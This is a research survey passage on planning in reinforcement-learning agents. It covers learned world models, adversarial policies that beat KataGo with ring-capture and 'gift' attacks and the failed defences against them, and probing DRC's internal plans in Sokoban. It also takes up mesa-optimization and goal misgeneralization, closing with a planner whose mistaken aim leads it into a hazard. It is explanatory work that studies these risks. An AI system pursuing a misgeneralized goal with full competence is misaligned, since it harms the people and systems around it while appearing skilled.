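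A usable model helps only if the planner scores its predictions well. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* reports results on a version of the two-room task in which the agent must go through a distant door to reach the goal. The best planner that reduced each predicted future to a single score succeeded in 26.5% of held-out cases. An agent that followed waypoints, using a separate controller for each short leg, succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%. Looking up the nearest recorded case also worked well. The learned representation was good enough for the waypoint method, so the first planner failed because of how it used its predictions.

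Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured the harm from poor scoring more directly. They studied Cosmos Policy, a network that generates a sequence of robot actions together with an image of the expected result. Executing the first sequence it generates is close to acting reactively. Sampling several sequences and executing the one with the best predicted result turns the network into a simple planner.

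The researchers saved 64 situations from four RoboCasa tasks and generated 16 candidate action sequences for each. They ran all 16 from the same simulator state, then let the policy finish each episode to see which candidates led to success.

| How the agent chooses one of 16 candidates | Success |
|---|---|
| At random | 50.2% |
| By the network's learned value | 51.6% |
| With knowledge of the real outcomes | 59.4% |

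Choosing among the 16 candidates with perfect knowledge of their outcomes would have raised success by about 9 percentage points, while choosing with the learned value raised it by about 1.4. That smaller gain was not distinguishable from zero, and it almost disappeared when the researchers broke ties at random. In 51 of the 64 situations, all 16 candidates succeeded or all failed, so no method of choosing could have helped. In a separate set of 48 situations, a more varied selection of candidates contained a successful action no more often than the first candidates generated.

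The 59.4% is a limit on what the agent could gain by changing one decision. Repeated choices could gain more, but the learned value again made little difference when the agent used it throughout an episode. Across 24 tasks, an agent that chose among four candidates at every decision had a success rate of 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for an agent that generated only one. The uncertainty range for the difference was from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.2.

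Searching harder can make the chosen plan worse if the search finds plans that score well only because the predicted score is wrong. This may have happened in a very small experiment in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026). The planner succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 rounds of plan improvement, 8 with 8 rounds and 7 with 12, and all the changes were in one scene.

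Planning had clearer benefits in *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where agents control teams such as a simulated robot's groups of joints or the units in a StarCraft battle. A frozen policy trained on recorded data proposes eight sequences of actions for the whole team. A separate world model predicts each sequence's rewards for up to eight steps, and the team executes the first action of the best sequence before planning again. Planning raised the average return in 26 of 30 settings compared with executing the policy's first proposal. The mean relative gain was 22%, including one unusually large gain.

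A further comparison also used eight proposals but chose one at random. The world model's choice did better in 23 of the 30 settings, so the benefit came at least partly from the predictions. This model had learned to predict rewards for the task, unlike the image scores that Yuan and colleagues tested. The rank correlation between its predicted returns and the real ones was 0.81 over eight steps and 0.65 over 16 steps.

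Zou and colleagues grouped the settings by how much room the reactive policy had to improve and how reliably the model ranked the candidates. Planning helped most where both were above the median. Where the policy had little room to improve, the gains were close to zero whether or not the rankings were reliable. In eight of the nine tasks, planning also helped more when the training data were of lower quality.

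All 30 settings tested the agents on tasks in their training data, but these two properties may also help explain results in unfamiliar situations. If a reactive policy performs worse in a new layout, planning has more room to help, but the new layout may also make the model's rankings of plans less reliable. PLDM's success in new mazes would be consistent with the policies failing while the model stayed accurate enough to rank plans. In the unfamiliar kitchens, the frozen model was apparently too inaccurate for its planner to use any room for improvement.

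## Chess, Go and Sokoban: networks with and without search in unfamiliar positions

A planner that fails in an unfamiliar kitchen may have a poor model, inaccurate value estimates or both. In board games, programmers can give the agent the exact rules, so the model is not at fault. A search agent's mistakes must then come from its value function, its policy prior or its search budget. An opponent can also steer the game into positions absent from the agent's training, which makes them unfamiliar even though the rules and the objective stay the same.

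### A weak opponent that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. Like AlphaZero, it chooses moves with MCTS. Go researchers call each MCTS simulation a visit.

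Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose sole aim was to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones with larger search budgets. It predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's policy network, whereas an ordinary self-play program uses its own.

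A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It set up positions in which KataGo's policy network passed while behind on points. Trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, the adversary won 99.9% of games against the policy network alone. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

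The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected version of KataGo. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
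| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two rows but not the last two. The rule makes little difference, since the adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits without it.

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly.

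Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Why more search helps only partly

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. To locate the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity differed most clearly in a few channels of one late layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

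Exact rules don't correct this kind of error, just as a perfect simulator couldn't fully make up for poor values in MuZero's Minipacman agents. The search reveals the danger to the ring only if it simulates the capture. A position with 200 legal moves has 8 million possible three-move sequences, so a search that tried everything would get little further than three moves ahead, even with 10 million visits. MCTS looks further ahead by following its policy prior, which was trained on games in which such rings were probably rare. By the time the capture is close enough for the search to find, it may be too late to save the stones.

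A third step of lookahead was enough to find the moved reward in the corridor, but KataGo still lost most of its games with 10 million visits per move. A search of that size takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

Search helps in these positions, but much less than in ordinary play. KataGo's policy network lost every game without search, and more search made the program's judgement of decisive positions more accurate. In ordinary play, search takes the same network from roughly professional strength to far beyond any human. MuZero's large gain from search in 9×9 Go also came in ordinary games. The exact effect of the largest search budgets is uncertain, because with 50 games each, the win rates of 82% and 72% have margins of error of more than 10 percentage points.

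These win rates measure the worst case, because an adversary searches for the positions in which its victim plays worst. They don't show how often KataGo misjudges unusual positions that arise by chance. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for about three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before. Such serious misjudgements may therefore be rare in normal play, even though an opponent can produce them at will.

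### Three defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an opponent was building a ring. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

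In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. In one of these, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, the researchers trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimate that, with 32,768 visits, their program plays at the level of top humans.

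They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defended program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
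| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Raising the defended program's search budget from 512 to 4,096 visits cut its losses to the separate adversary from 81% to 4% of games. But the last-round adversary still won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits. An operator who had tested only the separate adversary would have concluded that 4,096 visits were enough.

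In the gift attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, and this rule blocks the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained with the rule and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the sequence wouldn't have benefited KataGo even without the rule. The gift attack became less effective than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

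All the ring attacks look much alike to a human player, who can learn to defend against them from a short explanation. The defended programs didn't generalize nearly as well. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, but a ring with a slightly different shape or a different group inside it could defeat it again. Each new adversary in that experiment also took less compute to train than the program it attacked, with the separate adversary using under 5% as much and the last-round one 26%.

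Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only opponents like itself is unlikely to explore strategies that neither side uses. If it wrongly evaluates rings as safe, its opponent does too and never attacks them, so no game corrects the mistake. TD-MPC2's planner can similarly preserve errors in its value function.

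### A chess policy that copies a search engine

A network can learn chess by copying the moves of an engine that searches, and then play without searching. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. The training data contained more than 500 million positions from online games, and Stockfish had typically spent about 1.5 seconds finding the best move in each. The trained network reads a description of the board and gives a probability for each move in a single pass. It has no list of legal moves, so it must also have learned the rules from examples.

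Ruoss and colleagues developed this method in 2024. Mészáros and colleagues report that networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations have reached grandmaster level without search, but their own network is far weaker. It is rated 1550 in fast games on Lichess, a public chess server, which puts it near the middle of the players there.

To make some positions unfamiliar, the researchers removed the 0.43% of the data that had extra pieces of one type, such as a third queen, or that had two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The tests also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, and artificial positions with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks against a lone black king.

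| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

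The network followed the rules in new positions more reliably than it chose good moves. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all of which exposed its own king to capture. An engine with the exact rules wouldn't make these mistakes.

The last column is a rough measure of quality. Each puzzle normally has one good move, but other positions may have several, and a network that picks a different good move counts as wrong. With 15 knights against a lone king, many moves presumably win. A more lenient measure can be too easy. For example, the network's choice was among Stockfish's ten best moves in 88.8% of Chess960 starting positions, but neither player ever moved a pawn by a single square, which leaves at most 12 moves. A random choice among 12 moves would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

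Complete games give better evidence. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the network and five versions of Stockfish, weakened by adding noise to their search. They measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated d points above its opponent can expect the following share of the points:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

In standard chess, the network was 115 points stronger than the middle version of Stockfish, for an expected score of 66%. In Chess960, it was 124 points weaker, for an expected score of 33%. Unfamiliar positions thus hurt the reactive policy more than the engine that searched.

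The drop looks smaller on Lichess. The network was rated 1571 in Chess960, ahead of 42.9% of players, and 1550 in standard chess, ahead of 48.5%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and patterns, so shuffling the pieces weakens their play too. However, the researchers couldn't control who played against the network, and its opponents included other programs.

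The network did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. It finished last in the tournament, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 45 in 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows 76 as the total for both colours.) The network's input didn't indicate that the objective had changed. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is designed to play for checkmate, so the researchers used a version with built-in support for chess variants. The engine's advantage in Horde therefore came partly from having the new goal built in, whereas MuZero wasn't given the new goal in Meta-World.

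The reactive network lost ground to Stockfish in these tournaments, but it is also unclear how much of that was due to search. Stockfish evaluates positions differently, and its evaluation may carry over to Chess960 better than the network's does. A test of one network with its search on and off would remove this difference.

### Sokoban without a world model

A network that runs no explicit search might still plan internally, and researchers have looked for this most closely in Sokoban. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) by trial and error on levels with four boxes. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and each update to a square uses information from the neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. It keeps its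 memory between moves, so it can continue a calculation from one move to the next. The design does not require it to predict future states or compare sequences of actions.

DRC solved 99% of unseen levels after a billion training steps, and a large feedforward network solved 96%. I2A, an agent that simulates futures with a learned model, solved 84%, although its developers had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions. Agents could therefore succeed on new levels without an explicit world model, and having one was not enough for I2A to match DRC.

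Guez and colleagues then varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, DRC had a generalization gap of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 for a smaller version that ran one layer once per move. With only 1,000 levels, the networks solved fewer of even their training levels, apparently because they had too few easy levels to learn from before attempting harder ones. More varied training helped, as it did on Procgen, but two reactive networks trained on the same levels can differ greatly in how well they generalize.

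Adding boxes produced a similar difference. On levels with seven boxes, DRC's success rate fell by 3.5 points and the smaller version's by 18.5. In earlier work, I2A's had fallen by 34%. DRC also solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty when the experimenters gave it up to ten extra steps to compute before its first move. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory didn't benefit from the extra steps.

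Explicit search still had an advantage on the hardest levels. A nine-layer version of DRC solved 80% of them and finished the entire test in less than 48 minutes. A tree search that used the small DRC, a much weaker network, as its policy prior solved 94% but took 10 hours.

### Reading and changing the network's plans

DRC's ability to generalize and to use extra time suggests planning, but a collection of good heuristics might produce the same behaviour. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, examines the memory of a trained DRC directly. For every square, the researchers looked in this memory for the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be one of the four directions or "never".

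The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answers from the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for a square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network's memory therefore contained something like a plan for the level.

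A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the memory to see whether the agent's behaviour followed. The probe has a vector w for each answer k. To make the memory at one square, g, represent that answer, they added the vector:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. With random vectors of similar size, it did so about 30% of the time. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random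 vectors.

The plans also improved when the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, matching its later behaviour more and more closely. During training, plans appeared in the memory at about the time the agent began to benefit from waiting. In some examples, the network also formed workable plans in levels unlike those it had trained on, such as levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through.

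Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. They also used a more precise intervention, which raises the probe's score for a chosen direction to a target α and changes nothing if the score is already that high:

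$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Here h is the original memory and p is the probe's vector. Changing a box's planned direction made the box move in the new direction in 49% of cases. The rate was 83% when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a case as a success if the change worked for any direction that didn't obviously trap the box. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous measure.

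The high success rates in the hand-made levels may therefore overstate how easily an experimenter can control the agent elsewhere. They may also depend on Bush and colleagues repeating part of their intervention at every step. In the difficult levels, the network usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening. A network that can replace a bad plan imposed by an experimenter should also recover from some of its own mistakes.

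Taufeeque and colleagues also explain why the agent often walks in a small circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The decoded plans are worse than usual when a circle starts, and they improve about 60% faster per step than at comparable times outside circles. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training had apparently led the agent to delay its first push until its plan was better, which is roughly equivalent to adjusting how long it searches.

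### Planning without explicit search

Researchers disagree about how DRC arrives at its plans. Bush and colleagues found examples of the network extending routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and of it abandoning a route that turned out to be blocked. They compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

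Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that forms several plans, estimates the value of each and selects the best. They looked for such values in the network's memory and didn't find them. The waiting time a level required also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan in their network to individual channels of its memory, which represent how strongly the agent or a box tends to move in a given direction. This evidence is compatible with a network that repeatedly improves one plan, including by dropping parts that don't work.

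Either way, DRC is a reactive policy that works out a plan for a level it has never seen, so its success on new levels is poor evidence that an agent can manage without planning. The failures of simpler reactive policies, such as those that lost to PLDM in new mazes, may not extend to a network with this kind of memory. Richens and colleagues' theorem can't settle whether DRC contains a model, because it assumes that an agent can always return to earlier states, and a Sokoban player can't always undo a push.

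DRC's internal planning also has limits. The original network accepts only 10×10 boards because of its final layers, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that work on a board of any size. Without retraining of its other layers, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It also solved only 221 of 486 levels from the same collections that fitted on a 10×10 board, so board size explains only part of the failures. To test length separately, they used zigzag levels, which are long but straightforward. The modified network solved every zigzag board up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however long it waited.

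A breadth-first search with the exact rules should solve the 16×16 zigzag as reliably as the 15×15 one, because it can follow the corridor to the end and needs no value function. KataGo's search can't play most positions out to the end of the game, so it depends on learned values that fail when an opponent builds an unfamiliar ring.

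## Forecasting what an agent will do outside its training distribution

Anyone who understands breadth-first search can tell, without running it, that it should solve the 16×16 zigzag board in Sokoban. DRC fails on that board, and its success on smaller boards gave no sign that it would. Planning may therefore help an operator even when it doesn't raise the score, because someone who knows how an agent chooses its actions may be able to predict them in untested situations.

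### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A planning agent's choice follows from its world model, its objective and its search procedure.
2. If all three still hold in a new situation, an observer can work out the choice in advance.
3. An observer knows what a reactive policy will do only near the inputs on which someone has tested it.
4. Knowing whether an agent plans therefore improves forecasts of its behaviour in new situations.

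The corridor with the moved reward is the strongest example for the argument. An observer who knows the planner's old values, its new reward function and its search depth can calculate that it will go left if the depth is 3, or go right and then turn back at cell 5 if the depth is 2. The forecast for the depth-2 planner is correct even though the planner is incompetent at this task and earns nothing.

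The planners in the experiments are harder to predict because they contain learned parts. MuZero's choice depends on its policy prior and value function as well as its model. To predict the choice, an observer has to know what these networks will output in the new situation, just as with a reactive policy. Someone who knew only that KataGo searched 10 million positions per move would not have expected it to lose to a ring of stones that an amateur can anticipate.

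### When the model ignores the action

A learned model can also fail in a situation made up entirely of familiar parts. In Push-T, a standard robotics task, the agent pushes a block into a target position. In recordings of skilled behaviour, an agent that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can then predict the next state well by assuming that the agent approaches the block, whatever action it receives as input. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, express this as an average over the actions of the policy π that produced the recordings:

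$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da$$

Here T is the true transition function. If π always takes the same action in a given state, a model that ignores the action can fit the data as well as one that uses it. A planner whose model ignores the action predicts the same future for every plan, so it has no basis for choosing one.

Nam and colleagues built eight variants of four standard tasks. The positions and actions in each variant fall within the range of the training data, but their combinations are rare there. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to stay away from the block, which requires only ordinary movement. The researchers trained five kinds of world model on the original tasks, then used model-predictive control to plan with them in the variants. All five kinds sometimes failed.

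They then trained three simpler models on the exact positions of the agent and the objects, to rule out errors in interpreting images. Planning with these models worked as well as before, or better, in variants that required only free movement. It consistently got worse in variants where the agent had to handle objects, and prediction error there often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Avoid-T requires only free movement, so the image-based models' failure on it probably comes more from how they encode images than from the rules of movement.

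In a two-room navigation task, the image-based models predicted the new routes more accurately than the old ones, yet planning with them got worse. A low prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a planner will succeed. However, the planner in these tests carried out 25 steps before replanning, so it was more exposed to model errors than one that replans at every step. Nam and colleagues also didn't test reactive policies, which might have failed too.

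The study offers a way to find weak regions of a model before deployment. For a state s with recorded action a, the researchers replaced the action with each alternative a′ in a fixed set A and measured how much the model's output φ changed:

$$S(s)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'\in A}\lVert \phi(s,a)-\phi(s,a')\rVert$$

The score was lower in regions where the actions in the skilled behaviour varied little. A low score doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong, because in some states the action makes little difference. But if moving left and moving right should lead to different places and the model's output is nearly the same for both, an observer shouldn't base a forecast on what the planner would do there.

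### Predicting four agents in Sokoban

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) directly tested whether access to an agent's plans improves forecasts. They trained four agents on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker both search explicitly, and Thinker also learns how to use its world model. DRC is the recurrent network that forms plans internally, and IMPALA is an ordinary reactive policy. They then used a separate network, the predictor, to forecast each agent's next five actions on unseen levels, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five actions were right.

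Given only the current state and action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time. When it also received the path that MuZero's search had visited most often, its accuracy rose to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, this would correspond to a rise from 83% to 97% per action. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the forecasts only moderately.

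DRC's actions are hard to forecast from its plans, even after decoding them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, linear probes used to predict the agent's next ten actions directly from its memory did only slightly better than a baseline. The memory represents routes across the board, but it is usually unclear which route the agent will follow first.

This supports the argument, but Chung and colleagues also tried a second method. They ran DRC and IMPALA inside a learned world model for five steps and gave the simulated behaviour to the predictor. Its forecasts were then better than those it made from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. A reactive policy is a function, so an observer can run it on any input, tested or not. The observer may not know accurately which inputs the policy will receive, but a good model of the environment supplies them. The comparison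 somewhat favours the reactive agents, because the researchers didn't simulate the planners in the same way.

The advantage depended on the quality of the model. Chung and colleagues made the model worse by using a smaller network, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with no action, or blurring the agent's position. Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy for the planners than for the simulated reactive agents. A plan can still indicate the agent's next moves when the states it predicts are wrong, whereas a reactive policy in a badly simulated state may receive an input unlike anything in its training. When the researchers predicted whether an agent would step on a marked square within five moves, neither method was consistently more robust.

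All these forecasts were for Sokoban levels like those the agents had trained on, and the predictor learned from up to 50,000 examples of each agent's behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't test forecasts after a change of rules, reward or level type. The forecasts were also made only seconds ahead. MuZero forms its plan only once it has reached a situation, so anyone who wants a forecast before deployment has to construct that situation first.

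If a policy accepts many different goals, an observer can learn about it by asking for them. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows that a competent policy's choices reveal approximate transition probabilities, and it bounds the error. For a transition with true probability P, the estimate is off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where n is the maximum number of sub-goals in a sequence and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.06 for an event with a probability of 80%. For an event with a probability of 1%, it is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The policy may thus encode nothing useful about rare events, and an observer would have little basis for predicting how it would handle them. In experiments, the recovered models were accurate even for agents that fell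 well short of the theorem's standard of competence.

### Why training might favour search

An operator may not know whether an agent plans, because training can produce a planner that no one designed. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, examine when this is likely. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

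Their main argument is that search copes well with variety. Training has to find rules that work in every situation the agent might meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. They illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose there are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy, and training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. A network that applies x bits of its own search in each situation costs f(x) bits of training to produce. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, so the best x is

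$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

In an invented example, training has P = 100 bits of optimization to allocate, and building x bits of search into a network uses f(x) = x² of them. With 2 situations, the best network does 1 bit of search and relies on 49.5 bits of specific training for each situation. With 10 situations, it does 5 bits of search and has 7.5 bits of specific training for each. With 20 or more, training puts all 100 bits into search.

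Hubinger and colleagues add that a search procedure can be shorter than a full description of the behaviour it produces. For example, a list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general method for solving mazes. A training process that favours simple networks might therefore find the general method, even if it trained the network on only one maze. Memory that carries over from step to step should make learned search more likely, while a penalty on computing time should make it less likely. Building a search procedure such as MCTS into the agent should also reduce the pressure to learn another.

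They describe the model as a toy. It assumes that every situation requires a different policy, which is far from true in the environments covered so far. New Procgen levels share most of their rules with old ones, which is presumably why training reactive policies on more levels helps so much. DRC has memory and was trained on varied levels, so it fits the argument better, although researchers disagree about whether its internal planning counts as search.

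Hubinger and colleagues expect that if a network searches internally, its behaviour after a change of distribution will follow its mesa-objective (the objective its search optimizes) more reliably than a collection of learned rules would, because the network computes its behaviour from that objective. This would make the network easier to predict for someone who knew the objective. But training selects networks by their outputs, and two networks with different objectives can produce the same outputs. For example, if pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight behave identically until someone disconnects the button. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a network to have a coherent objective.

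### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition depends on what the system would do under other conditions rather than on what happens inside it.

In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gives it a 30% chance. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had a chance to learn this, the figures swap and the mouse should go left. If it still goes right, it isn't choosing its direction to get the cheese.

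The definition separates changes that a system can take into account before it settles on a policy from changes that come afterwards. An installed thermostat doesn't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room. But an engineer who knew the heater would do this would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning the same way, counting the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

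By this standard, a planner can adapt without any change to its weights if it receives an updated model, but not if its model is frozen. The planners in the LoCA test whose models still predicted the old reward could not adapt either. Running a search is therefore not enough to meet the definition, which depends on which parts of the agent can still learn.

Someone could reject both approaches and argue that only measured performance matters, so an operator should test the agent in as many situations as possible and ignore how it works. The Sokoban forecasts give this behavioural view some support, because the most accurate ones came from running reactive agents in a good simulation, without understanding their internal workings. The theorem about world models also holds regardless of an agent's architecture.

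Kenton and colleagues object to definitions based only on what a system actually does. Under such a definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would count as an agent whose objective is to block it, although the rock wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. Their own test also uses only behaviour, but it requires the experimenter to change the consequences of the system's actions. The practical disagreement with the behavioural view is therefore about which tests to run. Disconnecting the button in one room settles what the lamp agent's objective is, even after tests in a thousand rooms with working buttons have revealed nothing about it. The experimenter knows to disconnect the button because they have an idea of how the agent might work.

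### Skill that carries over and a goal that doesn't

Most of the evidence in earlier sections concerns an agent's competence, or how well it pursues a reward. Its aim, or what it pursues, can change separately. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a Procgen platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to move right, which earned the same reward in training as fetching the coin.

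A similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) shows that a raw score can misleadingly suggest partial success. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

More varied training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. Both remedies require the designer to know which two features to separate.

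Langosco and colleagues trained only reactive networks, using PPO, so their results don't show whether a planner would make the same mistake. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a design that might help, in which a built-in search uses a model trained directly to predict the reward. Training doesn't reinforce this model's wrong predictions when they happen to produce good behaviour. But if the coin is always at the end of the level during training, "reward at the coin" and "reward at the end" fit the data equally well, so the reward model can make the same error as the policy.

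A planner might contain two wrong aims. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent's policy had learned to move in a particular direction, while its value estimates depended on location. MuZero uses both a policy prior and a value function, and a larger search budget gives the value function more influence over the choice of action. If the policy prior and value function had learned different aims, the agent's apparent goal could change with its search budget.

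Zhao suggests that planners that propose their own targets can reduce the problem by learning to reject bad ones. An estimator that identifies unreachable targets removes some wrong goals, but it wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the wrong goal is the end of the level, which the agent can easily reach.

### Better planning with a wrong aim

An incompetent agent in a new situation can do damage only by accident. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal might be more dangerous, because it can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

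Suppose the reward in the corridor is still in cell 6 and cell 0 now contains a hazard, but the planner's faulty reward function places the reward in cell 0. The calculation is the same as for the moved reward. At depths 1 and 2, the planner moves back and forth near the right-hand end, earning nothing and doing no harm. At depth 3, it goes directly to cell 0 and enters the hazard.

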